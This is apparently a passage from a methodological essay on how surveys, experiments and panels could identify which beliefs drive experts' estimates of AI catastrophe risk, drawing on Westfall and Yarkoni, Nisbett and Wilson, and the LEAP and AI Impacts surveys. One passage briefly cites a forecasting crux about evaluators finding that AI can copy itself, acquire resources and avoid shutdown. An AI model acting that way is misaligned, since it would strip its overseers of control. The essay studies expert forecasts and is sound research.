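The reliability of a question is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people, rather than misreadings, passing moods or arbitrary choices between "agree" and "strongly agree". If two beliefs truly correlate at 0.8 and the question measuring each has a reliability of 0.4, the answers will correlate at only 0.32. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, describe 0.4 as fairly typical for a single question in psychology. Field measured each belief with a single statement.

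When researchers control for a poorly measured belief, part of its effect remains in the estimate for another belief. Westfall and Yarkoni illustrate this with 120 simulated summer days on which heat increases both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths have a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduces it to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot the day felt, which have a reliability of 0.4, reduces it only to 0.33. The link between sales and deaths remained statistically significant in 92% of 10,000 repetitions.

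The same thing can happen with catastrophe estimates. Suppose that trusting theoretical arguments leads people both to expect AI sooner and to give higher estimates, with a correlation of 0.6 in each case, while the belief about timing has no effect of its own. The researcher measures timing perfectly but trust imperfectly. The coefficients below are in standard deviations:

| Reliability of the question about trust | Coefficient for trust | Coefficient for timing |
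|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

If the researcher left trust out, timing would have a coefficient of 0.36. Controlling for trust with a question of typical reliability removes less than a third of this false effect, and the two beliefs appear almost equally important. Imperfect measurement therefore exaggerates the importance of beliefs that are easy to measure relative to vaguer ones. Surveys often measure timing by asking for a date, but they have to use looser questions to measure people's trust in theory, so their results may overstate the importance of timing.

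A larger sample makes the false result look more certain. About 850 AI Impacts respondents probably answered about both timing and extinction in 2023. With a sample of 850, the false coefficient of 0.25 would have a 95% interval from about 0.19 to 0.32. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate how often a test would find an effect that doesn't exist when both predictors have a reliability of 0.4. The rate is 19% with 300 people and underlying correlations of 0.4, and 76% with 30,000 people, even with correlations of only 0.2.

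Researchers can also mistake one belief for two. If two questions measure the same belief imperfectly, each captures part of it that the other misses, so both can have significant coefficients. Westfall and Yarkoni find that this would happen more than 65% of the time with 300 people, a reliability of 0.8 and a true correlation of 0.5 between the belief and the outcome. For example, agreeing that AI will be a tool and agreeing that people can always turn it off might both reflect general confidence in human control, so two significant coefficients wouldn't show that they are separate drivers.

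Asking several questions about each belief reduces the problem, since six questions that each have a reliability of 0.4 combine into a score with a reliability of about 0.8. Westfall and Yarkoni also recommend models that estimate measurement error and correct for it. They tested this on 604 adults who had completed two personality questionnaires. Ordinary regression often indicated that the extraversion scores from the two questionnaires each predicted behaviour separately, but the corrected model almost never did. When there is only one question, researchers can repeat the analysis with different assumed reliabilities and see whether the result holds. The corrected models need larger samples, though, and it is hard to find enough experts on AI risk.

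### How a belief can go with an estimate without driving it

Perfect questions and a huge sample would still leave open what influences what. The simplest alternative to a driver is a shared community or training, as in the sample that included Vera (the arrows mean "influences"):

expects AI soon ← community → high estimate

Recruiting concerned participants largely through one network, as the 2023 collaboration did, can produce this pattern. A community can also raise estimates without giving anyone new reasons. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) suggest that a high estimate has become a way to show commitment to the cause of AI safety. Participants in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues expected to follow their peers. The researchers think this is more likely because participants would take a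 change of mind among people they trust as a sign of new evidence than because they would conform, but they did not test this.

Researchers can check for a community effect by asking about a belief that is popular in the community but has little to do with catastrophe. If that belief correlates with high estimates as strongly as the other beliefs do, the community is probably responsible. Field's survey included a possible example, the statement that some AI systems may have a welfare of their own that people should care about. Safety researchers gave it an average of 4.29 out of 5, compared with 3.29 among academics, yet Field reports that it had little correlation with the other beliefs. This is only weak evidence against a community effect. The survey included only seven safety researchers, who would have produced a correlation of only about 0.1 between this belief and thinking the risks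 overstated, which is too small for a survey of this size to detect reliably.

A general habit of thought can have the same effect as a community:

doubts AI will have its own goals ← distrust of theoretical arguments → low estimate

One of Field's respondents objected to a text about AI because it extrapolated from past trends, which the respondent thought no scientist should do. Someone with this view has reason to reject forecasts of both rapid progress and catastrophe. Liron Shapira, who hosts debates about AI risk, has published a list of 11 points at which people abandon the argument for a high estimate. Ten are claims about AI or the world, such as that AI isn't a physical threat. The eleventh is that predicting doom is bad reasoning. Someone convinced of the eleventh may also agree with several of the others, but changing their mind about those might not affect their estimate.

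Distrust of theory could also lower someone's estimate by changing a belief. If it does so only by making them doubt that AI will have its own goals, that doubt is a driver of the estimate, even though the distrust caused it.

In other cases the estimate comes first:

high estimate → expects society to respond badly

Someone who is already alarmed may find every pessimistic claim more plausible. In Field's survey, respondents who said people should never build AI that outperforms the best scientists gave an average of 1.8 to the statement that people can always turn AI off, while those who wanted such AI soon gave 3.4. Presumably people oppose building it because they think it is dangerous, and not the other way round. It is harder to tell whether a belief about facts leads to alarm or results from it.

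The same reversal can happen when someone breaks an estimate into steps. Growiec and Prettner chose sets of four component probabilities to match totals that well-known experts had already given, such as Geoffrey Hinton's 50%. They present the sets as rough illustrations, and many others would have matched equally well. An expert could work backwards from their own estimate in the same way, as Vera may have done.

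A belief can also go with an estimate because it partly restates it:

judgment of the danger → answer about the belief

judgment of the danger → estimate

In Field's survey, 42% of respondents agreed that human-level AI "is too far away to be worth worrying about". This statement combines a belief about timing with a judgment about whether to worry. A similar problem affects one of the key drivers that Rosenberg and colleagues name, which is how often AI will develop goals that might lead to extinction. People who expect such goals to be common will usually give high estimates, because that belief already includes much of the outcome researchers want to explain.

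Finally, researchers may survey a field that people joined because of their beliefs:

expects AI soon → joins the field ← high estimate

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that selection of this kind inflates typical estimates, because people who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. Like uneven response rates, selection into a field can create a correlation. Imagine 1,000 people, half of whom expect AI soon and half of whom give high estimates, with no connection between the two. Everyone who expects AI soon or gives a high estimate joins the field, and the other 250 people don't. Among the 750 who join, half of those who expect AI soon give high estimates, compared with all of those who don't expect it soon. A survey of the field would show a correlation of −0.5, and researchers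 might conclude that expecting AI soon makes people less worried.

### Controlling for a belief that lies in between

Researchers often respond to possible confounders by adding more beliefs to the regression. This can hide a real driver if one of the added beliefs lies between the driver and the estimate:

expects AI soon → expects society to respond badly → high estimate

Here is the table of 100 respondents that included Vera, with the same numbers but different labels for the rows:

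| | Expect C by 2060 | Do not expect C by 2060 |
|---|---|---|
| Expect society to respond badly | 40 people, average estimate 20% | 10 people, average estimate 20% |
| Expect society to respond well | 10 people, average estimate 5% | 40 people, average estimate 5% |
| Everyone | 50 people, average estimate 17% | 50 people, average estimate 8% |

C is AI surpassing humans at nearly all intellectual work. Controlling for beliefs about society's response reduces the coefficient for timing from nine points to zero, just as controlling for membership of AI-risk circles did. But if the new diagram is right, the nine points are an effect of beliefs about timing, which they were not in the original example. If the people who expect C came to doubt it, the share of them who expect a bad response would fall from 80% to 20%, and their average estimate would fall by nine points.

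Both diagrams fit the same numbers, so no calculation on those numbers can show which diagram is right. The researcher has to know what came first. Someone's training usually predates their beliefs about AI, so controlling for it is fairly safe. Beliefs about timing and about society's response could each influence the other, and a survey that asks about both on the same day can't show which came first. Asking the same people again every year would help show which belief changed first.

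Controlling for the belief in between can make a belief that raises estimates appear to lower them. Suppose that general pessimism, like expecting AI soon, leads people to expect a bad response, and that it also raises their estimates. Among people who expect a bad response, those who do not expect AI soon must have some other reason for expecting one, and that reason will often be pessimism. Because pessimism raises their estimates, expecting AI soon may seem to lower estimates within this group.

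Beliefs that restate the estimate, such as the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, are the worst ones to control for. Whatever makes people worried also makes them disagree that the risks are overstated, so controlling for that belief in a regression would hide much of the effect of almost any driver.

### If nobody calculated the number

People may not derive their estimates from their beliefs at all. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three ways to justify a probability. Insurers use past accidents to estimate the risk of a car crash. Scientists can estimate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact from physics and records of smaller impacts. The third way is to rely on a forecaster's judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this is the only way available for extinction from AI, because there are no similar past events or reliable theory to estimate it from. They call such probabilities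 "feelings dressed up as numbers" and note that forecasters in the 2022 tournament did not use quantitative models in their written explanations, especially for what would happen after powerful AI arrived. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) agrees that experts are making best guesses with little empirical evidence, but says these guesses may be the best evidence available.

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly object to using these estimates in policy, but their argument also matters for anyone trying to explain the estimates. If estimates generally begin as feelings, people may make up their conditional forecasts only when a researcher asks for them.

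Some differences between estimates may also not come from beliefs. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Lina Khan, who, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the risk at only 15%. They would expect a techno-optimist's figure to be about a thousand times lower. If people translate the same degree of worry into very different numbers, beliefs will correlate less strongly with estimates than with worry. For instance, if half the variation in estimates came from how people turn worry into numbers, a belief that correlated at 0.5 with worry would correlate at only about 0.35 with estimates. Researchers could reduce this problem by also measuring worry in other ways, such as asking people to rank AI among other dangers.

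But a belief can drive an estimate that nobody calculated. A home buyer may feel that a house is worth about £300,000 without being able to derive the figure, and still offer more after learning that it has another bedroom. Likewise, Vera's belief about timing drives her estimate if expecting AI later would have made her less worried and led her to give a lower number. The theory of subjective probability doesn't require a validated method either. It requires only that a person's degrees of belief be consistent with each other, as Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* explains. So the estimates could still respond to people's reasons even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that they are unreliable measures of the danger.

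Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates change very little, because hardly any evidence about AI extinction could change someone's mind. They suspect the estimates mostly reflect what people already believed when they joined the AI or forecasting communities. Few participants changed their minds in the 2022 tournament, which gives this some support, but people who had already taken the arguments into account would also have had little reason to change their minds. The three concerned participants who cited the policy response when they lowered their estimates in 2023 may be counterexamples, but only if people can tell why they changed their minds.

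### Can people report their own reasons?

The best-known evidence that people often can't tell what influenced their judgments comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

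In another study, students watched a teacher who behaved either warmly or coldly. His appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both versions, but most of those who saw the cold version found them irritating. These students said the features had made them dislike him, when their dislike had actually made the features seem irritating. An expert could make the same mistake by sincerely citing a belief as the reason for an estimate when alarm about AI had produced the belief.

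Nisbett and Wilson also describe a study of numerical guesses, which is closer to forecasting. Sixty students estimated how people would behave on average in three experiments, some after hearing how one participant had behaved. Those who heard the example said they had relied on it moderately, whether it had influenced their guesses heavily or not at all. A forecaster who hears a colleague say 50% before choosing a number may judge the colleague's influence no better.

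Nisbett and Wilson argue that people infer what influenced them from what seems plausible, rather than observing it directly. As evidence, they report that outsiders who had only read descriptions of several of the experiments predicted much the same influences that participants had wrongly reported. People should therefore be right when the real influence is both noticeable and plausible. An argument about AI is a plausible reason for an estimate, and a more flattering one than wanting to fit in with colleagues, so experts are more likely to mention the argument even if fitting in mattered more.

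The studies have weaknesses, several of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people often failed too. Some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. The studies also leave open whether people could report their reasons accurately in other conditions, such as when interrupted while still deciding. *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* points out that Nisbett and Wilson did not doubt that people usually know what they think. Researchers can therefore trust an expert's statement that AI will arrive soon more than the same expert's claim that this belief is why their estimate is high.

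More recent evidence is more favorable to self-reports. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked participants to make 100 choices between pairs of homes or films, each described by nine attributes, and then to say how much each attribute had mattered. The average correlation between these answers and the weights that best explained the choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. About half of the participants in the home studies had used only one attribute, which made the task easy, but excluding people who did so lowered the correlations only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Participants also described their own choices more accurately than observers who had seen all of those choices, so they seem to have known something that observers could not infer.

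These results may be compatible with the older ones. Morris and colleagues asked about attributes that participants had seen on a screen and knew to be relevant, whereas nobody thought to consider the influence of the stockings' position. Experts might be good at reporting which arguments they find most convincing, but poor at noticing the effect of their community or of the first estimate they heard. This is only a guess, because choosing a home is a matter of preference, while an estimate of catastrophe is a judgment about the world that may have formed over years.

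Researchers could adapt the method to separate these effects by asking an expert to estimate the risk in many invented futures that differ in when powerful AI arrives, whether it has its own goals and how well society responds. Because researchers would choose the combinations, features that go together in people's beliefs could vary independently. The expert's answers would show how much each feature affected the estimates, and researchers could compare this with the weights the expert reported. The answers wouldn't show why the expert considers one future more likely than another.

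Researchers should run a similar check on the explanations that participants gave in 2023, since Rosenberg and colleagues relied largely on them to identify the key drivers of the disagreement. Outsiders could read a participant's beliefs and estimate, but not the explanation, and guess which beliefs most influenced the estimate. If their guesses closely matched the participant's explanation, the explanation might still be right, but it would be little better evidence than an outsider's guess.

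## What happens to estimates when beliefs are changed by experiment or by events?

When an expert explains an estimate, researchers learn what the expert thinks their reasons are. Researchers get more direct evidence that a belief affects the estimate if the belief changes and they can see whether the estimate changes too. They can change the belief by giving information to some people and not to others, or they can wait for events to change it.

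### An experiment that could identify a driver

Suppose researchers recruit people like Vera and toss a coin for each of them. Heads means reading a text arguing that AI will probably surpass humans at nearly all intellectual work by 2060 (C), and tails means reading something unrelated. Afterwards everyone gives a probability for C and a catastrophe estimate. The results are invented:

| | Average P(C) | Average catastrophe estimate |
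|---|---|---|
| Read the text about C | 60% | 14% |
| Read something unrelated | 50% | 12% |
| Difference | 10 points | 2 points |

Because a coin decided who read what, the two groups should be alike in their training, their friends and their trust in theory, apart from chance differences. None of these confounders can then explain the gap in estimates. Dividing one difference by the other gives the effect of the belief:

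effect = difference in estimates / difference in belief = 2 / 10 = 0.2

The estimate rises by a fifth of a point for each extra point of probability people give C. This figure is the two-point rise in the estimate divided by the ten-point rise in the probability of C, and economists call it an instrumental-variable estimate. The division is necessary because no text convinces everyone, so the two-point rise alone understates the effect of a full change of mind.

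Unlike Vera's written calculation, this experiment could distinguish between her two possible histories. If she derives her estimate from her belief about timing, each one-point change in P(C) should move her estimate 0.2 points in the same direction, because P(U | C) − P(U | not C) is 24% − 4%. If she settled on 20% years ago and adjusts her other numbers to fit, her estimate should barely change. But an unchanged estimate is evidence that the belief doesn't drive it only if the belief itself changed. If both groups had given 50% for C, the text would have failed to persuade anyone.

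Detecting an effect this small takes a lot of people. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, answers to the general extinction question had a standard deviation of 23 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference, each group would need:

n = 2 × (2.8 × 23 / 2)² ≈ 2,070 people

(The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84, as in the formula for correlations.) About 390 people in each group would be enough if everyone also gave an estimate beforehand and the two estimates had a correlation of 0.9. Even that is far more experts than took part in the 2023 collaboration or Field's survey.

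### When a text changes more than one belief

The division gives the right answer only if the text affects the estimate solely through the chosen belief. Suppose the text about C also frightens readers, and the fright adds one point to their estimates whatever they think about timing. The ratio becomes 3 / 10 = 0.3, while the true effect is 0.2. The error is larger if the text is less convincing. A text that raised P(C) by only two points would add 0.4 points through the belief and one point through fright, for a ratio of 1.4 / 2 = 0.7.

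When an experiment changes one belief, some of the resulting changes in other beliefs do not bias the result. If readers come to expect AI sooner and conclude that governments will have less time to prepare, their new view of governments is part of the effect of timing. But if the text includes complaints about slow governments, those complaints influence readers separately, and the researcher will wrongly attribute their effect to timing.

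The person or machine delivering information can influence beliefs separately from the information itself. In earlier experiments, conversations with an AI system reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, apparently because the system offered facts tailored to each person. But *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* notes that participants may also have found a machine less partisan than a human. It reports that the conversations still reduced belief when people thought the AI was human. Studies of AI risk could likewise keep an argument fixed while changing who appears to make it.

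Randomising which text people read does not randomise the beliefs that researchers measure afterwards. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, participants debated either a human or GPT-4 and then guessed which it had been. Those who thought they had faced an AI had 37% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view (95% interval 3% to 83%). The paper warns that this is only a correlation. Believing that the opponent was an AI may have made people more willing to agree, or agreeing may have affected their guess. Similarly, if a text about AI changes readers' beliefs about control and also raises their estimates, the experiment does not show that one change caused the other.

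One way to reduce these problems is to give both groups nearly the same message. AI Impacts' latest survey offers a convenient pair of facts. According to Portfolio, the researchers surveyed gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but put the date for automating every occupation at 2098. A researcher could tell half the participants about the first date and half about the second. Both groups would hear a date from the same survey, so trust in the source or the mere act of thinking about AI could not easily explain a difference between them. (Either date is misleading alone, so the researcher should reveal the other at the end.)

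Researchers can make a further check by asking participants beforehand when they expect such machines. Someone who had expected them in 2030 should move to a later date on hearing 2042, and someone who had expected them in 2080 should move to an earlier one. If expecting AI sooner raises people's estimates, the first person's estimate should fall and the second's should rise. A message that merely alarmed people would raise both. A researcher who hadn't asked for dates beforehand might see little average change, because the two shifts cancel out, and conclude that the message had no effect.

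### Field's four texts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* includes an experiment of roughly this kind. Between two rounds of rating the nine statements about AI, each respondent read a short text that the survey software had chosen at random:

- an excerpt in which Stuart Russell, the author of a leading AI textbook, summarises the fear that AI will pursue the wrong goals
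- Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a warning about technology that deals mainly with fields other than AI
- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid scenario set in the near future
- a *WIRED* article about a way to block malicious uses of AI, which didn't mention human-level AI or extinction and served as the baseline

Afterwards, respondents were slightly less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated and slightly more inclined to say that researchers should be concerned about them. The changes were too small to distinguish from chance, and the texts had similar effects.

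Field takes this as a sign that experts hold robust worldviews that are hard to change. The experiment was too small to support that conclusion. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. With groups of that size, a comparison of two texts has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least 0.87 standard deviations. On the statement that the risks are overstated, that is about one point on the five-point scale, the difference that would result if every reader of one text moved from "agree" to "neutral" and nobody else moved. Few texts that take less than five minutes to read could change opinions that much.

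If people's ratings before and after had a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first round would reduce the smallest detectable difference to about 0.6 standard deviations. But comparing three texts with the baseline on nine statements requires 27 comparisons. If these were independent and no text had any effect, there would still be about a 75% chance of at least one significant result.

About a fifth of the 111 respondents also dropped out before the final part. If more skeptics dropped out of the group given Aschenbrenner's scenario than out of the group given the *WIRED* article, the remaining groups would no longer be alike, and their estimates could differ even if nobody had changed their mind.

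A larger version of the same experiment still couldn't identify which beliefs drive people's estimates. The texts differ in author, tone and length as well as in what they claim, and each touches on several beliefs. Readers may also take away something different from what the researcher intended. One respondent, asked what was most problematic about the reading, complained that the United States was copying Europe by restricting AI development. And without catastrophe estimates, the experiment could show whether beliefs changed but not whether estimates changed with them.

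### An evening at Harvard

By contrast, the survey at Harvard University measured estimates but not the beliefs behind them. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens everyone with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares also wrote the study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

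Of about 180 people present, 89 completed the survey both before and after. Their mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, counting each answer as the midpoint of the range the person chose. Of the 89, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and six chose a lower one. The median moved up a whole range, from 40–60% to 60–80%, which makes the change look larger than it was. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale.

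People who said they had known less about the arguments moved more (the table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about them):

| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

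The overall rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Kestin and Soares calculate that the results are 3,734 times as likely if people tended to move up in the observed proportion as they are if upward and downward moves were equally likely. But that calculation doesn't show why people moved up. Attendees may have found the arguments convincing, or they may have felt that a higher answer was expected of them after an hour with the speaker. Some might have raised their estimates because they had thought about the question for longer. Kestin and Soares treat the link between higher estimates and greater confidence as a sign of genuine changes in belief, but an audience influenced by the mood of the room could also become more confident.

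The organisers would have needed a control group to separate these explanations. Most simply, they could have handed each arrival a random card saying whether to answer before or after the talk. Comparing the two groups would have ruled out an effect of answering twice, though not the pressure to agree with the speaker. A follow-up survey a month later could have shown how much of the change lasted once people were away from the speaker.

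Missing answers are a smaller worry. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left because they disliked the talk. If none of the 40 had changed their estimates, the average rise would have been 4.4 points instead of 6.4. To cancel the rise, they would have had to lower their estimates by about 14 points each.

The pattern by familiarity makes sense if people respond mainly to arguments they haven't heard before. That could also help explain why the well-read skeptics in the 2023 collaboration barely moved. But the organisers asked about familiarity only after the talk. Someone who had just changed their mind may have chosen "a little" because they felt they couldn't have known much beforehand. Asking before the talk would have avoided this problem.

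Even with a control group, the event could have shown only that the arguments together raise estimates. An attendee who went from 50% to 70% might have come to expect AI sooner, to doubt that anyone can control it, or to trust long arguments more. To find out which, researchers would have needed to ask attendees about those beliefs and present different arguments to different audiences.

### Testing people's predictions about themselves

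Events can change beliefs that no short text would change. Researchers can also use events to test conditional forecasts. If someone says their estimate would be 35% given an event C, researchers can ask again after C happens.

A crux can resolve "yes" at any time before its deadline, but it can resolve "no" only when the deadline passes, which for most of the 2023 cruxes is the end of 2030. The delay matters for the best shared crux, whether evaluators such as METR will find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, because most of the agreement it was expected to produce came from a "no". People should still adjust their estimates a little as time passes without a "yes". Riley gave such a finding a 55% chance. If it was equally likely to come at any time, and half the period passed without one, Riley's probability should fall to 33% and the catastrophe estimate from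 30% to about 27.5%, a change no larger than the rounding in Riley's original answer.

Events are also hard to interpret when they resemble a crux without resolving it. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart of the software tasks that AI can do. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the model succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert three hours and six minutes. This strong evidence of technical skill might sensibly make a forecaster more worried, but it doesn't resolve the crux about self-copying and avoiding shutdown.

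Government action can also fall just outside a question's wording. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, shortly after that survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The directive didn't count because the models were already public. It may still change people's opinions, just as three concerned participants lowered their estimates in 2023 before any policy question resolved.

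In the 2022 tournament, according to Rosenberg and colleagues, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites work showing gold-level performance on the 2025 problems, so the superforecasters' date was ten years too late and the experts' was five. If beliefs about the speed of AI progress drive catastrophe estimates, the superforecasters had more reason to raise theirs, and the gap between the groups should have narrowed. Testing this would require asking the same people for new estimates, using the 2022 wording.

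The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* notes that it is hard to attribute a later change in someone's estimate to a single event, because many events happen at once and participants forecast each crux separately. Suppose a person at 10% would go to 20% if either of two events happened. If the second event adds no information to the first, both together should leave them at 20%. If each is independent evidence of danger, the odds rise by a factor of 2.25 twice, and the person should reach 36%. An estimate of 30% after both events could be an overreaction or an underreaction, depending on how much the evidence overlaps.

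The clearest tests may come from cruxes that people dismissed. Eve, the skeptic at 3%, told the Forecasting Research Institute that major AI-assisted cyberattacks would not change her estimate. If such attacks happen and she raises it to 6%, citing the attacks, the zero score for that question was wrong. We can tell this without knowing how large the right update would have been.

People can also change their estimates without learning anything new about AI. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%*, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum describes assigning probabilities to 11 claims and calculating a risk of about 37.5%. That seemed too high, so the writer adjusted it for possible biases and arrived at 3.38%. A year later the estimate was 17.42%. Some of the 11 probabilities had changed, but the writer considers the error in the adjustment method more fundamental. A researcher who had tracked only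 the 11 claims would have missed part of the reason for the fivefold increase.

### Following the same people over time

Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has questioned a fixed group of experts, superforecasters and members of the public in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Following the same people is the best way to see whether beliefs and estimates change together. Vera's community, training and temperament probably stay much the same from one year to the next, so they can't explain why her estimate rose between two surveys. The researcher compares changes instead of levels:

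change in estimate = a + b × change in belief + error

Anything that stays constant for each person and has a constant effect drops out of this equation, but things that change do not. If Vera takes a job at an AI safety organisation, her new colleagues may alter both her beliefs and her estimate. Or she might become alarmed first and revise her beliefs afterwards.

LEAP has already recorded one belief changing. In mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026, panelists rated the impact AI would have by 2040 on a scale devised by Nate Silver. Level 7 is the technology of a decade, such as credit cards, level 8 the technology of a century, such as electricity, and level 9 the technology of a millennium, such as agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the Forecasting Research Institute found these changes in the average expected level:

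| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Difference between them | 0.36 | 0.17 | −0.19 |

The gap between experts' and superforecasters' ratings of AI's impact roughly halved in nine months. If beliefs about AI's importance drive catastrophe estimates, the groups' estimates should have moved closer together too. But the scale measures the size of AI's impact, whether good or bad, so a panelist could raise their rating because they expected more cures for disease. Among experts, 57.5% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, as did 69.8% of superforecasters.

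Individual answers changed more than the averages suggest. While 74% of the panelists stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% rose and 11% fell by more than a point. A survey of different people each year would have shown only the small net rise. Because the panel follows the same people, researchers can test whether the catastrophe estimates of those who changed their answers moved in the same direction.

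Unfortunately, some of this movement is probably noise. The difference between two answers contains the random error of both, while much of what the person really thinks cancels out:

reliability of the change = (reliability of each answer − correlation between waves) / (1 − correlation between waves)

If answers have a reliability of 0.8 in each wave and a correlation of 0.7 between waves, the reliability of the change is (0.8 − 0.7) / (1 − 0.7), or about a third. A regression on changes would then show only about a third of the belief's true effect. Researchers could measure each belief more reliably, or wait longer between waves so that people's real opinions have more time to change.

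Events can also happen while a survey is open, which creates something close to an experiment. The 2026 wave was open from 20 April to 11 May, and METR published its result for Mythos on 8 May. Only panelists who answered in the last few days could have known about it. Comparing their answers with the earlier ones would show the immediate effect of the news, if people who answer close to a deadline are otherwise like everyone else. They may not be, but the panelists' answers from 2025 would help researchers correct for that.

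The next wave, in May and June 2026, did ask about catastrophe. The event was the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years because of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for forecasts under two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities:

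| Catastrophe by | Slow progress to 2030 | Rapid progress to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The rapid scenario seems to have made experts more worried about AI relative to other dangers. The median expert attributed about 30% of all catastrophic risk to AI in the slow scenario and 67% in the rapid one. If the rapid scenario had raised every risk in proportion, AI's share would have stayed the same. However, people who consider two scenarios side by side may exaggerate the contrast. Showing each panelist only one, chosen at random, would remove that problem.

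Later waves could test whether experts revise their estimates as these forecasts imply. An expert with the median views who shifted 30 points of probability from the slow scenario to the rapid one should raise their estimate for 2100 by 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 points. If experts come to expect rapid progress but don't change their estimates, beliefs about speed matter less than their conditional forecasts imply.

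Researchers would need to measure each panelist's probability for the rapid scenario directly. An early LEAP question instead asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the closest match to reality. The average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario, which is not the same as giving rapid progress a 23% chance. Every expert could be sure that 23% of the panel would choose it, and so be equally sure that the majority would not. The Forecasting Research Institute reworded its report after criticism, according to a comment under its *Introducing LEAP*.

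A panel's views may change differently from those of the wider field. Members drop out, and those who remain have spent months answering questions about AI, which may make them better informed than other experts.

### Asking new people each time

AI Impacts surveys a new set of researchers in each round, so estimates may differ between rounds because researchers changed their minds or because different people answered. Suppose 60 of 100 researchers put the chance of extinction at 5% and 40 put it at 10%, so the median is 5%. Then 50 newcomers join the field, of whom 10 say 5% and 40 say 10%. Now 70 people say 5% and 80 say 10%, so the median has doubled to 10%, even though nobody has changed their mind.

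Estimates can also differ between studies because the studies recruit different experts. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a median of 12% for a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. In 2026, the experts in LEAP gave 10% even assuming rapid progress, and 2% assuming slow progress. The tournament's 30 or so AI experts included people who study existential risk for a living, while LEAP also recruits economists and industry leaders, so the lower figures don't mean that experts have become less worried.

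Public forecasting platforms have the same weakness. The conditional pairs from the study by McCaslin and colleagues will record on Metaculus what forecasters expected to think after each indicator resolved. But anyone can join or leave the platform before then, and news dramatic enough to settle an indicator will probably attract new forecasters.

Surveying new people each round also measures change less precisely than surveying the same panel again. If people's estimates in two rounds have a correlation of 0.8, a survey with new respondents needs five times as many people per round as a panel does to detect the same average change. Matching a panel of 264 would take about 1,320 people per round, very close to the number who answered AI Impacts' general extinction question in 2023.

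Its last three rounds gave the following medians. The dates are when respondents thought there was an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task:

| Survey | Date for such machines | Chance of extinction or similar |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 5% |
| 2024 | 2042 | 10% |

The median estimate stayed at 5% when the forecast date moved 12 years closer, then doubled when it moved another five. If beliefs about timing drove the estimates, one might expect the larger rise to accompany the larger move. The doubling probably exaggerates the change, since the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3% between 2023 and 2024. The 95% interval for that rise is roughly zero to four percentage points, assuming that about half of the 1,489 people who answered some version of the question in 2024 received the general one and that their answers varied as much as in 2023.

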